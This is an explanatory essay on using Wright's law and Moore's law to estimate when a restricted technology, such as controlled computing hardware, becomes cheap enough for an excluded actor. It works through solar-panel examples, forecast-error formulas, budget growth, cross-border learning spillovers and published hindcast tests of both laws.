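# Wright's law and Moore's law as forecasts of when a restricted technology becomes cheap

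## What the two laws say and what a restriction needs from them

Wright's law and Moore's law are empirical rules for forecasting how fast a technology becomes cheaper. Moore's law, in its general form, predicts that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while Wright's law predicts that it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (all units made to date) doubles. Manufacturers have long used rules of this sort to plan production, and energy modellers use them to estimate what future power sources will cost. The laws can also help forecast how long a restriction will last if it works only because the restricted thing is expensive. Export limits on fast computers depend partly on such expense, as does an encryption key chosen so that an attacker could break it only by spending a ruinous amount.

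The planner of such a restriction needs to know when the cost of a capability, C, will fall to B, the smaller amount that the actor they want to keep out can spend. This is the affordability date, and the time from the start of the restriction until then is the restriction's shelf life. If a capability costs $10 million and the actor can raise $100,000, the cost must fall to a hundredth of its present level before the actor can afford it. The two laws concern only C, but B may be as uncertain, since a group that finds a rich sponsor brings the date forward without any technical progress.

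Knowing the shelf life is useful even to a planner who cannot lengthen it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use "access effect" to mean that falling costs let more actors reach a given level of AI performance. In their account, the success of protective measures depends on the time between a large developer's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users. Where cost is the main barrier for those users, that time is roughly the shelf life, and any work on defences has to be finished within it.

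### Wright's law

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright aircraft company when he published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. He had begun studying how cost varied with quantity in 1922, according to Colasuonno's 1967 US Air Force thesis, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. Wright plotted cost against an airplane's place in the production sequence and got a straight line on logarithmic scales. His evidence was thin by later standards. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime bomber production, that Wright's sequence included fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other.

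A straight line on logarithmic scales means that equal multiples of output bring equal percentage falls in cost. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, describes the pattern that became standard in aircraft assembly: the fourth plane took 80% as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. As a formula,

c = a · Q^(−ω)

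where c is the cost of a unit, Q is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and ω is a positive constant that differs between technologies. The learning rate, the percentage fall in unit cost for each doubling of Q, equals 1 − 2^(−ω). An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of about 20%. (Older writers would call this an "80% curve", naming it after the cost that remains.) At that rate, a device that costs $100 when its makers have produced 1,000 of them will cost $80 at 2,000, $64 at 4,000 and about $51 at 8,000. Every step down is the same percentage, but each one takes twice as many new units as the step before.

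Learning rates vary widely. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1984 survey in which the vast majority were between 5% and 40%, which corresponds to exponents of roughly 0.07 to 0.7.

Wright used the average cost of all the airplanes built so far, rather than the cost of each new one. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's cost-estimating guidance, gives an example with a 90% slope. If the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each, the first 20 will average $90 and the first 40 will average $81. Units 11 to 20 therefore average $80 each, and units 21 to 40 average $72. New units cost less than the running average, though both figures fall by 10% per doubling. Unit cost is the version that matters for an affordability date, because an actor who wants to buy a restricted device pays for the next unit.

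Wright's findings on airplanes were much narrower than a general law of cost. His best-known result was about labour. Materials and overhead also became cheaper with quantity, but the 2019 paper *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* notes that he found material costs much less responsive to experience than labour costs. He also assumed that there would be no major design change during a production run. Hirschmann applied the idea to oil refining, maintenance and plant construction, and found that the curve was flatter where machines set the pace of work. It was about 90% for an operation that was three-quarters machine work, compared with 80% for one that was three-quarters assembly by hand.

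The Boston Consulting Group extended the idea to overall cost in 1966 and coined the term "experience curve". Henderson recounts in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that the main evidence came from semiconductors. In one of two patterns the firm saw there, inflation-adjusted prices fell by about 25% each time the industry's accumulated output doubled. Henderson went too far in thinking the effect so universal that its absence was "almost a warning of mismanagement or misunderstanding." As Way and colleagues observe, minerals and fossil fuels mostly have an exponent near zero, because their costs have not fallen much over the long run, and many other technologies show no such decline either. Wright's law in its general form is therefore a hypothesis to check for each technology, and the exponent has to come from the record of that technology or of closely related ones.

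### Moore's law

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, described a trade-off in making them. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but beyond some point too many of the finished chips fail. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

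Moore drew his line through only five points, for the years 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the prediction. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years, according to the museum's biography of him.

Moore's famous prediction was about the number of components on a chip, not their cost or price. But in the same 1965 article, he also expected the manufacturing cost per component in 1970 to be a tenth of its 1965 level, a fall of about 37% a year. Later writers generalised this kind of forecast. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) treats an exponential fall of cost with time as the general form of Moore's law, because cost over time can be compared across technologies, including those that contain no transistors.

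Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, trace how the idea spread. Researchers saw exponential improvement in other computer hardware, such as hard drives, whose performance depends on physical factors unrelated to the density of transistors. Others then looked at products that had nothing to do with computing and found the same shape there, usually with a much slower decline. The formula is

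c(t) = c(0) · e^(−μt)

where c(0) is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then and μ is the annual rate of decline in the logarithm of cost. For slow declines μ is close to the ordinary percentage: a μ of 0.10 means a fall of about 9.5% a year. For fast ones the two drift apart, and Moore's 37% a year corresponds to a μ of 0.46.

### Time or production

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright followed particular airplane designs as the number built went up, while Moore followed a succession of new designs over the years. In their general forms, both laws apply to a whole technology through all its changes of design, but Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production and Moore's relates it to time. The two laws give the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate. The difference matters a great deal for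 a restriction, because a restriction can change how much is produced but not how much time passes.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, describe progress under Moore's law as inexorable, meaning that it depends on time and not on anything a policymaker controls, such as research spending. A planner who believes this can estimate when a technology will become affordable and prepare for that date, but cannot change it. Under Wright's law, cumulative production is a proxy for the effort people have put into a technology, so the planner's decisions affect the forecast. A ban that shrinks the market slows the accumulation of experience and so delays the date when the technology becomes affordable.

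A restriction may also have the unwelcome effect of moving production elsewhere. If the excluded buyers turn to another supplier or build their own factory, experience accumulates there instead. How much this matters depends on whether Q counts the world's production or a single producer's, which the formula doesn't specify.

Way and colleagues, writing about investment in clean energy, make the same point by comparing technologies with shares. Buying a share does not ordinarily make the company better, but buying more of a technology that follows Wright's law makes later units cheaper. By reducing production, a restriction therefore leaves later units a little more expensive than they would have been. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) find Moore's law more convenient than Wright's law, and just as good, for forecasting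 under business as usual. They say Wright's law can be used to answer questions about policy, provided that experience really does cause the fall in cost. A good fit between cost and production does not establish that it does.

A forecaster using Moore's law needs a present cost and a rate of decline, while one using Wright's law also needs a forecast of production, as Nagy and colleagues note. For a restricted technology, production may be the hardest number to get, because the production that matters most could be in places that publish no figures.

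One also should not read Moore's law too literally as a law of time. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore first meant his prediction as a way to interest customers in more complex chips, and it later became a guiding principle for the whole industry. Chips became cheaper because engineers and investors worked to make them so, and time was a good predictor because they kept working. A restriction severe enough to disturb that effort could change μ, and the formula has no term that would let a planner foresee the change.

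### Cost, price and access

So far "cost" has referred to several things that a planner needs to keep apart. Unit cost is what a producer spends to make one more unit. Market price is what a buyer pays for it. Forecasters often have to treat the two as one because some records contain unit costs and others contain prices. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their "cost" may be either.

The price of a product can fall much less than the labour needed to make it. Mishina studied the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War. Each airframe took 142,837 hours of direct labour in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944, a fall of almost 90%. The price the US government paid Boeing fell by only 40%, from $242,200 for the first plane of the mass-produced version to $144,824 for the last. A forecast that applied the labour curve to the price would have predicted about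 $26,000. Materials made up most of an airplane's total cost, and the later planes were also better.

Price can also lag behind falling costs. In the other pattern that Henderson reports from semiconductors, prices stayed constant in current dollars for long periods and then began a steep, lengthy decline. A producer without strong competitors can keep its savings as profit for years. Someone who tracked only the price during those years would conclude that the technology had stopped improving, and would predict that it would become affordable much later than it actually does.

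Whether to forecast the market price or the unit cost depends on how the excluded actor would get the capability. A buyer pays the market price, but an actor that has to make the technology itself bears its own unit cost, which may be far above that of established producers if it has little experience and cannot draw on anyone else's.

Choosing a unit to price is also difficult. Nagy and colleagues point out that a transistor in a modern chip may perform very differently from a separate transistor of earlier decades, and that no single number captures a technology's performance. A restriction normally targets a capability, such as breaking a certain cipher or training a model to a certain standard, so the price of a component is useful only with an estimate of how many components the task requires.

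The task also requires other equipment, materials and skilled people, which may not become cheaper at the same pace. Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs of a working solar power system have not dropped as fast as the cost of the panels in recent years. Suppose a capability costs $1 million, of which $900,000 is for equipment that is rapidly getting cheaper and $100,000 is for specialists whose pay is not falling. As the equipment gets cheaper, the total approaches $100,000 but never drops below it. An actor with $150,000 will be able to afford the capability somewhat later than the equipment trend alone would suggest. An actor with $80,000 will never be able to afford it unless the specialists' work also becomes cheaper or unnecessary.

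An actor who can pay the full cost may still not get the capability. Pilz and colleagues caution that access to large amounts of computing power does not guarantee a powerful AI model, because training a model at that scale is a difficult engineering problem that needs talented researchers. Skilled people may be unwilling to work for the actor at any wage, and a seller may refuse the order. In such cases the actor gets the capability after the affordability date, or not at all.

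A restriction can also end before the affordability date. When a developer publishes a trained model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, other people can use the model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues regard this kind of spread as irreversible. A restriction that relied on the cost of training that model ends on the day of release, even if both laws put the affordability date years later.

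## How each law dates the fall in cost, and when the dates differ

Where cost is what keeps an actor out, a planner can get the affordability date from either law with a few lines of algebra. Under Moore's law the cost after T years is C · e^(−μT). Setting that equal to the budget B and taking logarithms gives the shelf life:

T = ln(C/B) / μ

How long the restriction lasts depends only on the ratio of cost to the actor's budget. A fall from $10 million to $1 million takes as long as one from $1,000 to $100, and each further tenfold fall adds the same number of years. The restriction therefore lasts only twice as long if the actor can afford a ten-thousandth of the cost rather than a hundredth.

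Wright's law measures the wait in units produced. The cost falls from C to B once cumulative production has grown by a factor of (C/B)^(1/ω), which is very sensitive to the learning rate. For a tenfold fall in cost, cumulative production must reach about 90 times its present level at a 30% learning rate, about 1,300 times at 20%, and nearly four million times at 10%.

To turn units into years, the planner has to assume a path for production. The simplest assumption is that cumulative production grows at a steady logarithmic rate r, so that after T years it has grown by the factor e^(rT). Then

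T = ln(C/B) / (ωr)

In years the learning rate matters less. Cutting it from 20% to 10% slightly more than doubles the wait.

### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

The two formulas give the same date when μ = ωr. As Lafond, Bailey and colleagues recount in their study of experience curves, Sahal was the first to point out, in 1979, why this should so often be the case. Suppose that cost falls exponentially, c = c(0) · e^(−μt), and that cumulative production grows exponentially, Q = Q(0) · e^(rt). The second equation gives t = ln(Q/Q(0))/r. Putting that into the first removes time altogether:

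c = c(0) · (Q/Q(0))^(−μ/r)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of μ/r. The result, known as Sahal's identity, holds whatever causes cost to fall. Even if cost fell exponentially for reasons unrelated to production, a plot of cost against cumulative production would show a straight line on logarithmic scales as long as production also grew exponentially. Nagy and colleagues checked the identity on 62 data sets by estimating the exponent directly and comparing it with μ/r, and the two agreed closely.

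The identity also explains some exponents that would otherwise seem implausible. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the cost of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, fell by about 4% a year while cumulative production grew by only about 2%. The resulting exponent of 1.68 implies a learning rate of 69%, meaning that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by more than two-thirds. Few people would expect so large an effect, and other things were probably lowering the cost while production grew slowly. A planner who took such an exponent literally would greatly overestimate what a limit on production could achieve.

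Booms and slumps in production do little to separate the two laws. A boom should speed up the fall in cost under Wright's law and make no difference under Moore's, but Wright's law depends on cumulative production, whose growth varies much less than that of annual output. If a technology's past output equals 20 years of production at the present rate, making 20% more than planned in a year raises the total by 6% instead of 5%. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this effect. When output grows at an average rate g, the variance of the growth rate of cumulative production is tanh(g/2) times the variance of the growth rate of output (tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and tanh(g/2) is close to g/2 when g is small). With output growing at 10% a year, the standard deviation for cumulative production is a little over a fifth of that for output. For styrene, a raw material for plastics,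 the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for the growth of annual output and less than one for cumulative production.

The logarithm of cumulative production has risen in an almost straight line over time. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) explains that when both time and cumulative production are put into one equation, the estimates become unstable and their margins of error very wide. A planner whose policy is about to change how fast production grows cannot tell from past data which law will hold afterwards, because the two laws agree on that data.

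### A tenfold fall in the price of solar panels

Varying the production of a single technology is the best way to see how far the dates can separate. Photovoltaic modules, or solar panels, are not restricted, but they have a long record of both price and output. From 41 years of data, Lafond and colleagues estimate that μ is 0.121, r is 0.318 and ω is 0.38, where this value of ω corresponds to a learning rate of 23%. The product ωr is 0.1208, almost exactly μ.

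If an actor can afford a tenth of the present price, the price must fall by a factor of 10, whose natural logarithm is 2.303. Dividing that by the annual rate of decline in log price gives 19.0 years under Moore's law (2.303/0.121) and 19.1 years under Wright's (2.303/0.1208). Cumulative production would grow about 428-fold in that time.

The table shows how long the same tenfold fall in cost would take if a restriction changed the path of production. Its last column uses a mixed model in which, at the historical pace of production, half the annual decline comes from time passing and half from experience. Lafond and colleagues' study of wartime production found a roughly equal split on average for American military goods. The table applies that split to solar panels only as an illustration.

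| What happens to production | Moore's law | Wright's law | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues to grow as before | 19 years | 19 years | 19 years |
| Annual output halves at once, then grows at the old rate | 19 years | 21 years | 20 years |
| The growth rate of cumulative production, r, halves | 19 years | 38 years | 25 years |
| Annual output stays flat | 19 years | about 1,150 years | 30 years |

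The Moore column does not change, because its formula does not include production. When r halves to 0.159, the wait under Wright's law doubles. In the mixed model, the half of the decline due to time continues at 0.0605 a year, while the half due to experience drops to about 0.030. The total rate is 0.091 a year, so the wait is 2.303 / 0.091, or about 25 years.

The second row needs care because "halving production" can mean halving either its level or its growth rate. A ban that removes half the buyers but leaves the other half growing at the old pace delays the technology by only about one doubling of cumulative production, which takes a little over two years at this rate of growth. In general, removing a share s of the market in this way delays the date by about ln(1/(1−s))/r, so even losing nine-tenths of the market would add only about seven years. To double the shelf life, a restriction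 has to hold down the growth rate itself for decades.

If yearly output stays flat, the total made so far no longer grows at a steady rate, so the planner needs to know that total. Lafond and colleagues estimate missing early production by assuming that output had always grown by a constant percentage each year, which makes the past total equal to the present year's output divided by that percentage. At the photovoltaic growth rate of about 37% a year, the total is 2.7 years of present output. For it to grow 428-fold, factories must make another 427 times that amount, which would take about 1,150 years at the present rate. Counting production continuously instead of year by year gives about 1,340 years.

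If production stayed flat, the price would still halve in the first 14 years, but the second halving would take another 87 years and the third more than 500. These long waits come from extending a power law far beyond the conditions under which anyone has measured it, so they should not be read as a prediction that cheap solar panels could be a millennium away. The exponent of 0.38 comes from four decades in which output grew unevenly, by an average of about 37% a year, and Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely falls much for any technology in their database. The data therefore contain little evidence about what happens when production stays flat for long. The evidence that does exist suggests that improvement would not stop completely. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee that found significant technical improvement where hardly any production experience had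 accumulated.

The Wright forecast depends heavily on the assumption that only production lowers cost. In the mixed model, if half the historical decline would have happened anyway, the wait with flat output drops from about 1,150 years to 30. A planner who expects a restriction to freeze output should treat any very long Wright forecast as a sign that it goes beyond the evidence, and should plan on whatever part of the decline might continue without production.

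The two laws can also give different dates when there is no restriction, because exponential growth in production has to end. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at present growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their deployment must slow before then. By extending the time trend, as Moore's law does, they forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Using Wright's law and plausible scenarios for slower deployment, they forecast $12 to $15. These costs are 50% to almost 90% higher, but at a decline of about 12% a year, solar power would reach a given price only three to five years later. They consider the difference small compared with the general uncertainty of the forecasts.

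### From a cost forecast to a range of dates

A single affordability date suggests more precision than either law can provide. To attach a range to it, one needs a model of how costs stray from their trend. The older practice was to fit a line through past costs and treat each year's departure from it as temporary, so that an unusually cheap year says nothing about the next. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

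y(t) = y(t−1) − μ + n(t)

where n(t) is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Each year's cost starts from the last year's, falls by the usual amount and receives a new shock, which is never undone. A forecast therefore starts from the latest cost, wherever the old trend line may be.

Two kinds of error build up over a horizon of τ years. There will be τ new shocks, and since they are independent their variances add up to K²τ. The forecaster also does not know the true μ and has to estimate it as the average of m past yearly changes. The variance of that average is K²/m. The error in it repeats every year of the forecast, so it grows in proportion to τ and its variance in proportion to τ², which gives K²τ²/m. Together,

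error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks account for most of the forecast error at first, but error in the estimated trend contributes equally once the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. The trend is the average yearly change, which equals the total change divided by the number of yearly changes, m. It therefore depends only on the first and last costs in the record, and an unusual cost in either year will distort it.

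For photovoltaic modules, K is 0.153, so the price departs from its trend by about 15% in a typical year. The 41 years of data give 40 yearly changes, so at a horizon of 19 years the term in brackets is 19 + 361/40, or 28.0. Its square root is 5.29, and multiplying by 0.153 gives a standard deviation of 0.81 in the logarithm of cost. The price after 19 years could easily be above or below the forecast by a factor of 2.25. Dividing 0.81 by the yearly decline of 0.121 converts the standard deviation to time, about seven years.

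That conversion is only approximate, since errors are smaller at earlier dates and larger at later ones. It is better to ask directly how likely it is that the cost will be at or below B after τ years. Farmer and Lafond do this for two competing technologies, and the same calculation works with a budget in place of the rival:

probability = Φ( (μτ − ln(C/B)) / (K · √(τ + τ²/m)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. For the tenfold fall in module prices, the probability is about 2% after 10 years, 24% after 15, 50% after 19 and 80% after 26. The chance reaches one in ten between the 12th and 13th years, and nine in ten only in about the 31st. The late side of the range is much longer than the early side.

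These figures ignore autocorrelation, the tendency of good years to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond had to assume fairly strong autocorrelation to match the past errors of this kind of forecast. With their value, the standard deviation at 19 years is about nine years instead of seven, and the one-in-ten date moves earlier, to about the 11th year.

The formula also gives the chance that the cost is below the budget on a particular date. The chance that the cost has been below the budget at some time by that date is higher, because the cost can dip and then rise again. An actor who needs to buy only once can take advantage of such a dip.

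The median forecast of 19 years may be a poor date to plan around, because there is an even chance that the restriction will have failed by then. If the restriction only protects a commercial advantage, early and late errors may be about equally harmful, and the median is reasonable. If it is holding back a weapon or an attack that cannot be undone, being ready ten years too soon wastes some money, but being ready five years too late may defeat the purpose. In that case, a planner should decide what chance of early failure is tolerable and work back to a date. Someone who accepts one chance in ten would want defences in place within 11 or 12 years.

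A restriction that slows the decline in cost also makes the date harder to predict. When r halves, Wright's law puts the median at 38 years, and the error formula that Lafond and colleagues derive for the law gives a standard deviation of about 16 years at that horizon. Shocks to cost are as large as before, but each now equals twice as many years of progress. The 16-year figure assumes that the planner knows the future path of production, an assumption Lafond and colleagues make in order to test the law by itself. In practice, uncertainty about production adds to the error.

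### When the budget moves too

So far the excluded actor's budget has stood still while the cost came down to meet it. If the budget grows at a logarithmic rate b, the gap closes from both sides, and the shelf life under Moore's law becomes

T = ln(C/B) / (μ + b)

If b is 0.05, meaning the budget doubles roughly every 14 years, the wait for solar panels falls from 19 years to 13.5 years. Under Wright's law, the denominator is ωr + b.

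A growing budget will eventually cover almost any cost that rises more slowly, so it shortens the delay a restriction gains by slowing production. Without budget growth, halving r adds 19 years to the wait. With b at 0.05, it adds only about seven, taking the wait from 13.5 years to 21. Budget growth has the largest effect when output is flat, cutting the wait from some 1,150 years to about 28 and closing more than half of the gap between cost and budget.

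Each doubling of a group's budget brings forward the date when it can afford the technology by ln(2)/μ, or 5.7 years at the photovoltaic rate, whether the budget doubles at once or over time. A planner who cannot tell whether a group has $100,000 or $400,000 is therefore uncertain about that date by more than 11 years, before counting any uncertainty about the technology. The range is wider for technologies that improve more slowly. If the cost falls by 5% a year, the same fourfold difference in budget shifts the date by about 27 years.

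### Whose production counts

A forecast from Wright's law depends on cumulative production, Q. A planner can count the world's production, the target's own production, or the production of a civilian good that uses the same parts. This choice can change the forecast as much as the learning rate does, because it affects both the starting total and how fast that total grows.

Suppose the world has made a million units of a device, and a country cut off from outside knowledge has made 1,000. With the photovoltaic exponent of 0.38 and a common starting cost, the country's next unit costs about 14 times as much as the world's. But its cost can fall faster at first because its cumulative total is so small. If it makes another 1,000 units every year, its cost halves in about five years, compared with 18 years for a world where cumulative production grows by 10% a year. The country's next halving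 takes 32 years unless it expands its output. A planner who applied the world's rate of decline to the country would therefore underestimate how fast its cost falls in the first few years, while extrapolating from its early progress would overestimate the decline in later decades.

Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, show the effect with electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. One newer kind relies on a membrane and expensive metals such as platinum. If its cost falls as the total capacity of all electrolysers ever installed grows, the starting base is about 24 gigawatts, nearly all of the older kind. If its cost falls only as installations of its own kind grow, the base is about 1 gigawatt. At a learning rate of 20%, halving the cost of its core component from $600 to $300 per kilowatt requires an 8.6-fold increase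 in the base in both cases. That means about $60 billion of purchases with the shared base and about $3 billion with the separate one.

The narrow count looks better here because it starts from today's cost and a small base. This does not show that isolation makes technology cheap. Atouife and Jenkins stress that when regions learn separately, lowering the cost in all of them takes more total production and investment, because each must repeat what the others have done. A restriction is meant to force this repetition.

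Solar panels give an idea of how long isolation might delay a fall in cost. Helveston, He and Davidson (2022), in *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*, modelled what would have happened if China, Germany and the United States had each shifted gradually, over ten years, to learning only from panels installed at home. They kept each country's learning rate and yearly installations unchanged. By 2020 prices would have been 54% higher in China, 83% higher in Germany and 107% higher in the United States. At the long-run rate of decline in solar panel prices, those gaps correspond to delays of roughly three and a half to six years. A small country with few installations of its own would fall further behind than these large markets. The model assumes that no knowledge crosses borders once the transition is over, so its result is closer to an upper limit for countries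 of this size than to a forecast.

Knowledge usually leaks between manufacturers. Atouife and Jenkins list the routes: workers who change jobs, joint ventures, licences, investment across borders, and suppliers who sell everyone the same production equipment, with the know-how built into it. Baumgärtner and Farmer see signs of this in the costs of solar and wind projects apart from the panels and turbines themselves, such as installation and permits. When a country's costs for these differ from the world average, the gap fades with a time constant of five to seven years, even though such costs might be expected to depend mostly on local experience. They think this is plausibly due to learning that spills over from other countries. However, these were open markets in which nobody was trying to keep installation methods secret.

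The evidence for chips, which matter more to actual restrictions, is older. According to the wartime study's survey of earlier research, Irwin and Klenow found strong spillovers in 1994 between firms in different countries making DRAM memory chips. The seminar slides *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors* report that there had been no rigorous work on learning in chipmaking since then, although the industry had changed a great deal.

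The kind of restriction also affects which production to count. A ban on selling a finished product mainly slows the growth of production, and the excluded country can still learn from whatever others publish, license or sell. Limits on manufacturing equipment, foreign investment or the movement of engineers can prevent the country from learning from producers elsewhere, so that its own production becomes the relevant total. Atouife and Jenkins recommend separate regional curves for such cases, and give export controls on manufacturing equipment as an example. They add that separate curves overstate the division between regions if foreign firms set up factories inside the restricted region and bring their methods.

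In the third possibility, where a civilian product uses the same parts, the restricted product's own sales can have almost no effect on when costs fall. Suppose a military computer uses 2% of the output of a line of chips, and ordinary office machines use the rest. If a ban removes that 2% and the rest of the market grows as quickly as solar panels have, Wright's law predicts that the cost of the chips will fall about three weeks later than it would have without the ban. The planner should then forecast the civilian market, which the restriction does not affect, and the choice between Wright's law and Moore's law makes little practical difference.

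Engineers have to judge how similar two products must be to share a curve. Solar panels and computer chips both start from polysilicon, a purified form of silicon, but Helveston and colleagues note that the purity needed for solar panels is several orders of magnitude lower, so growth in solar production might make some steps of chipmaking cheaper without affecting the hardest ones. Where a product has both shared and specialised parts, the planner can forecast the cost of each part over time from that part's own cumulative production, then add up the costs. The capability becomes affordable when the sum falls to the budget, and by then most of the remaining cost may come from the specialised parts.

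## Tests of both laws on past prices of about sixty technologies

A forecast of when a technology will become affordable is only as reliable as the law behind it, and a close fit to past costs is weak evidence for a law. When a cost has fallen steadily for 20 years, several different curves will fit the data closely but give different forecasts for later years. A hindcast is a harder test, in which the researcher fits the law only to data up to a chosen past year and compares its forecasts with the costs that followed.

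### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues published the first large contest of this kind in 2013. They used every record they could find that met a few conditions. It had to give yearly production as well as cost or price, for at least ten years with none missing, and the unit had to keep its function throughout. This yielded 62 technologies in chemicals, hardware, energy and a mixed group, with records of 10 to 39 years. The contest had six entrants, the last three of which carry the names of the researchers who proposed them:

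| Formula | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | The year |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | This year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Nordhaus | The year and cumulative production |

Goddard's formula attributes the whole decline to economies of scale, so a factory that makes more this year has lower costs this year, regardless of how much it made before. Nordhaus's formula divides the decline between time and experience, like the half-and-half calculation for solar panels, but estimates each one's share from the technology's own record.

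For every technology, Nagy and colleagues took each possible starting year, fitted the formulas to all the earlier data and forecast the cost in each later year. They measured each error as the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the actual and forecast costs, so a forecast three times too high counts as much as one three times too low.

A simple average of these errors would be misleading. Errors grow with the forecast horizon, and a forecast made in 1980 for 1990 shares nearly all its data with one made in 1981 for the same year. The team therefore fitted a model to the errors themselves, 37,745 of them, in which the square root of an error's size grows in a straight line with the number of years ahead, τ:

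√|error| = (a_f + a_d) + (b_f + b_d) · τ + noise

Here a_f is a formula's starting error and b_f is the yearly growth in its error, while a_d and b_d adjust them for each technology. The noise term accounts for the correlation between neighbouring forecasts. Treating the technology adjustments as random draws from a single distribution reduced the number of parameters from 620 to 16.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. All values of a_f were between 0.16 and 0.19, and all values of b_f were between 0.024 and 0.028. With mid-range values, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. Errors from Moore's law grew faster than those from Wright's, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula was clearly worse over short periods, which suggests that past production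 matters as well as present scale. But it was not much worse, so economies of scale may account for much of what the other formulas predict.

The formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past prices well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Putting both variables into one equation probably made the estimates of their effects unstable. Errors in the two estimates cancel in the past data but may not cancel in the forecast. A planner who believes that both time and production matter should therefore use outside evidence to decide how much weight to give each, rather than estimate the weights from a single short record.

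The growth in forecast error varied about ten times more between technologies than between the laws. Starting from an average error, a twenty-year forecast would miss the cost by a factor of 2.7 with the formula whose error grew most slowly and 3.5 with the one whose error grew fastest. The same calculation across technologies gives factors from 1.3 to nearly 10. Beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Someone setting a shelf life can therefore judge the likely error better from how erratic the technology's past costs have been than from which law was used.

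### Can a forecaster know how wrong a forecast will be?

Nagy and colleagues followed the older practice of starting each forecast from the fitted trend line, which helps explain why their errors were already large after one year. Farmer and Lafond found that their random walk, which starts from the latest cost, was more accurate on average, especially over short periods. They wanted to know whether the size of forecast errors is predictable, and they tested only Moore's law, so their results do not help to choose between the two laws.

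From 66 technologies they kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They based each forecast on six years of costs, or five yearly changes, because a short window allows many more tests. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. The errors grew with the horizon as the random-walk formula predicts, once the formula allowed for good years tending to follow good years. Without that allowance, the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

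Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in Moore's law forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though fewer technologies had records long enough to show this. One possible reason is that production grows more slowly as a product matures, which Moore's law doesn't account for. Nagy and colleagues also suspected that Moore's law would do worse over long periods, but because information technology had improved at an accelerating rate over many decades. A planner therefore can't assume that long forecasts from Moore's law always err in the same direction.

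Longer fitting windows reduced the errors by about as much as expected if each technology's underlying trend stayed the same. The longest window in the main comparison, sixteen yearly changes, worked best. This favours using the whole record rather than only the last few years, at least for a technology with no obvious break in its history.

Technologies that improved faster also had more erratic costs. Across the 53 technologies, the standard deviation of the yearly change in log cost was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the annual rate of decline. This makes the price of a fast-improving technology harder to predict, but not necessarily the date when it becomes affordable. If log cost falls by 0.5 a year, a tenfold fall takes 4.6 years, and random shocks alone give that date a standard deviation of under two years. If log cost falls by 0.05 a year, the tenfold fall takes 46 years and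 the standard deviation is about eight years. These figures assume that the forecaster knows the trend exactly, so they understate the uncertainty, especially for the slow technology.

The 6,391 forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because many of them overlap and long records produce far more of them than short ones. A single 79-year series on American milk accounts for 1,270, a fifth of the total, and according to Lafond and colleagues it measures performance rather than cost. Farmer and Lafond found that their results changed little when they gave every technology equal weight. To allow for the overlap, they also compared the forecast errors with those from simulated data sets of the same size and shape.

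### A slight advantage for Wright's law

Lafond and colleagues then applied the random-walk approach to Wright's law to compare the two laws on equal terms. They related each year's change in log cost to that year's change in the log of cumulative production, again using windows of five yearly changes. They used 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. They left out DNA sequencing because they had no production data for it, and electric cookers because production had not grown.

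In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size, so when one law predicted too fast a fall in price, the other usually did too. Wright's law was slightly more accurate at the longest horizons, but Lafond and colleagues put little weight on this result because there were so few forecasts at that range. Both laws extend the same past trend and are wrong when it changes, so their agreement is no reason for a planner to feel more confident in a predicted date.

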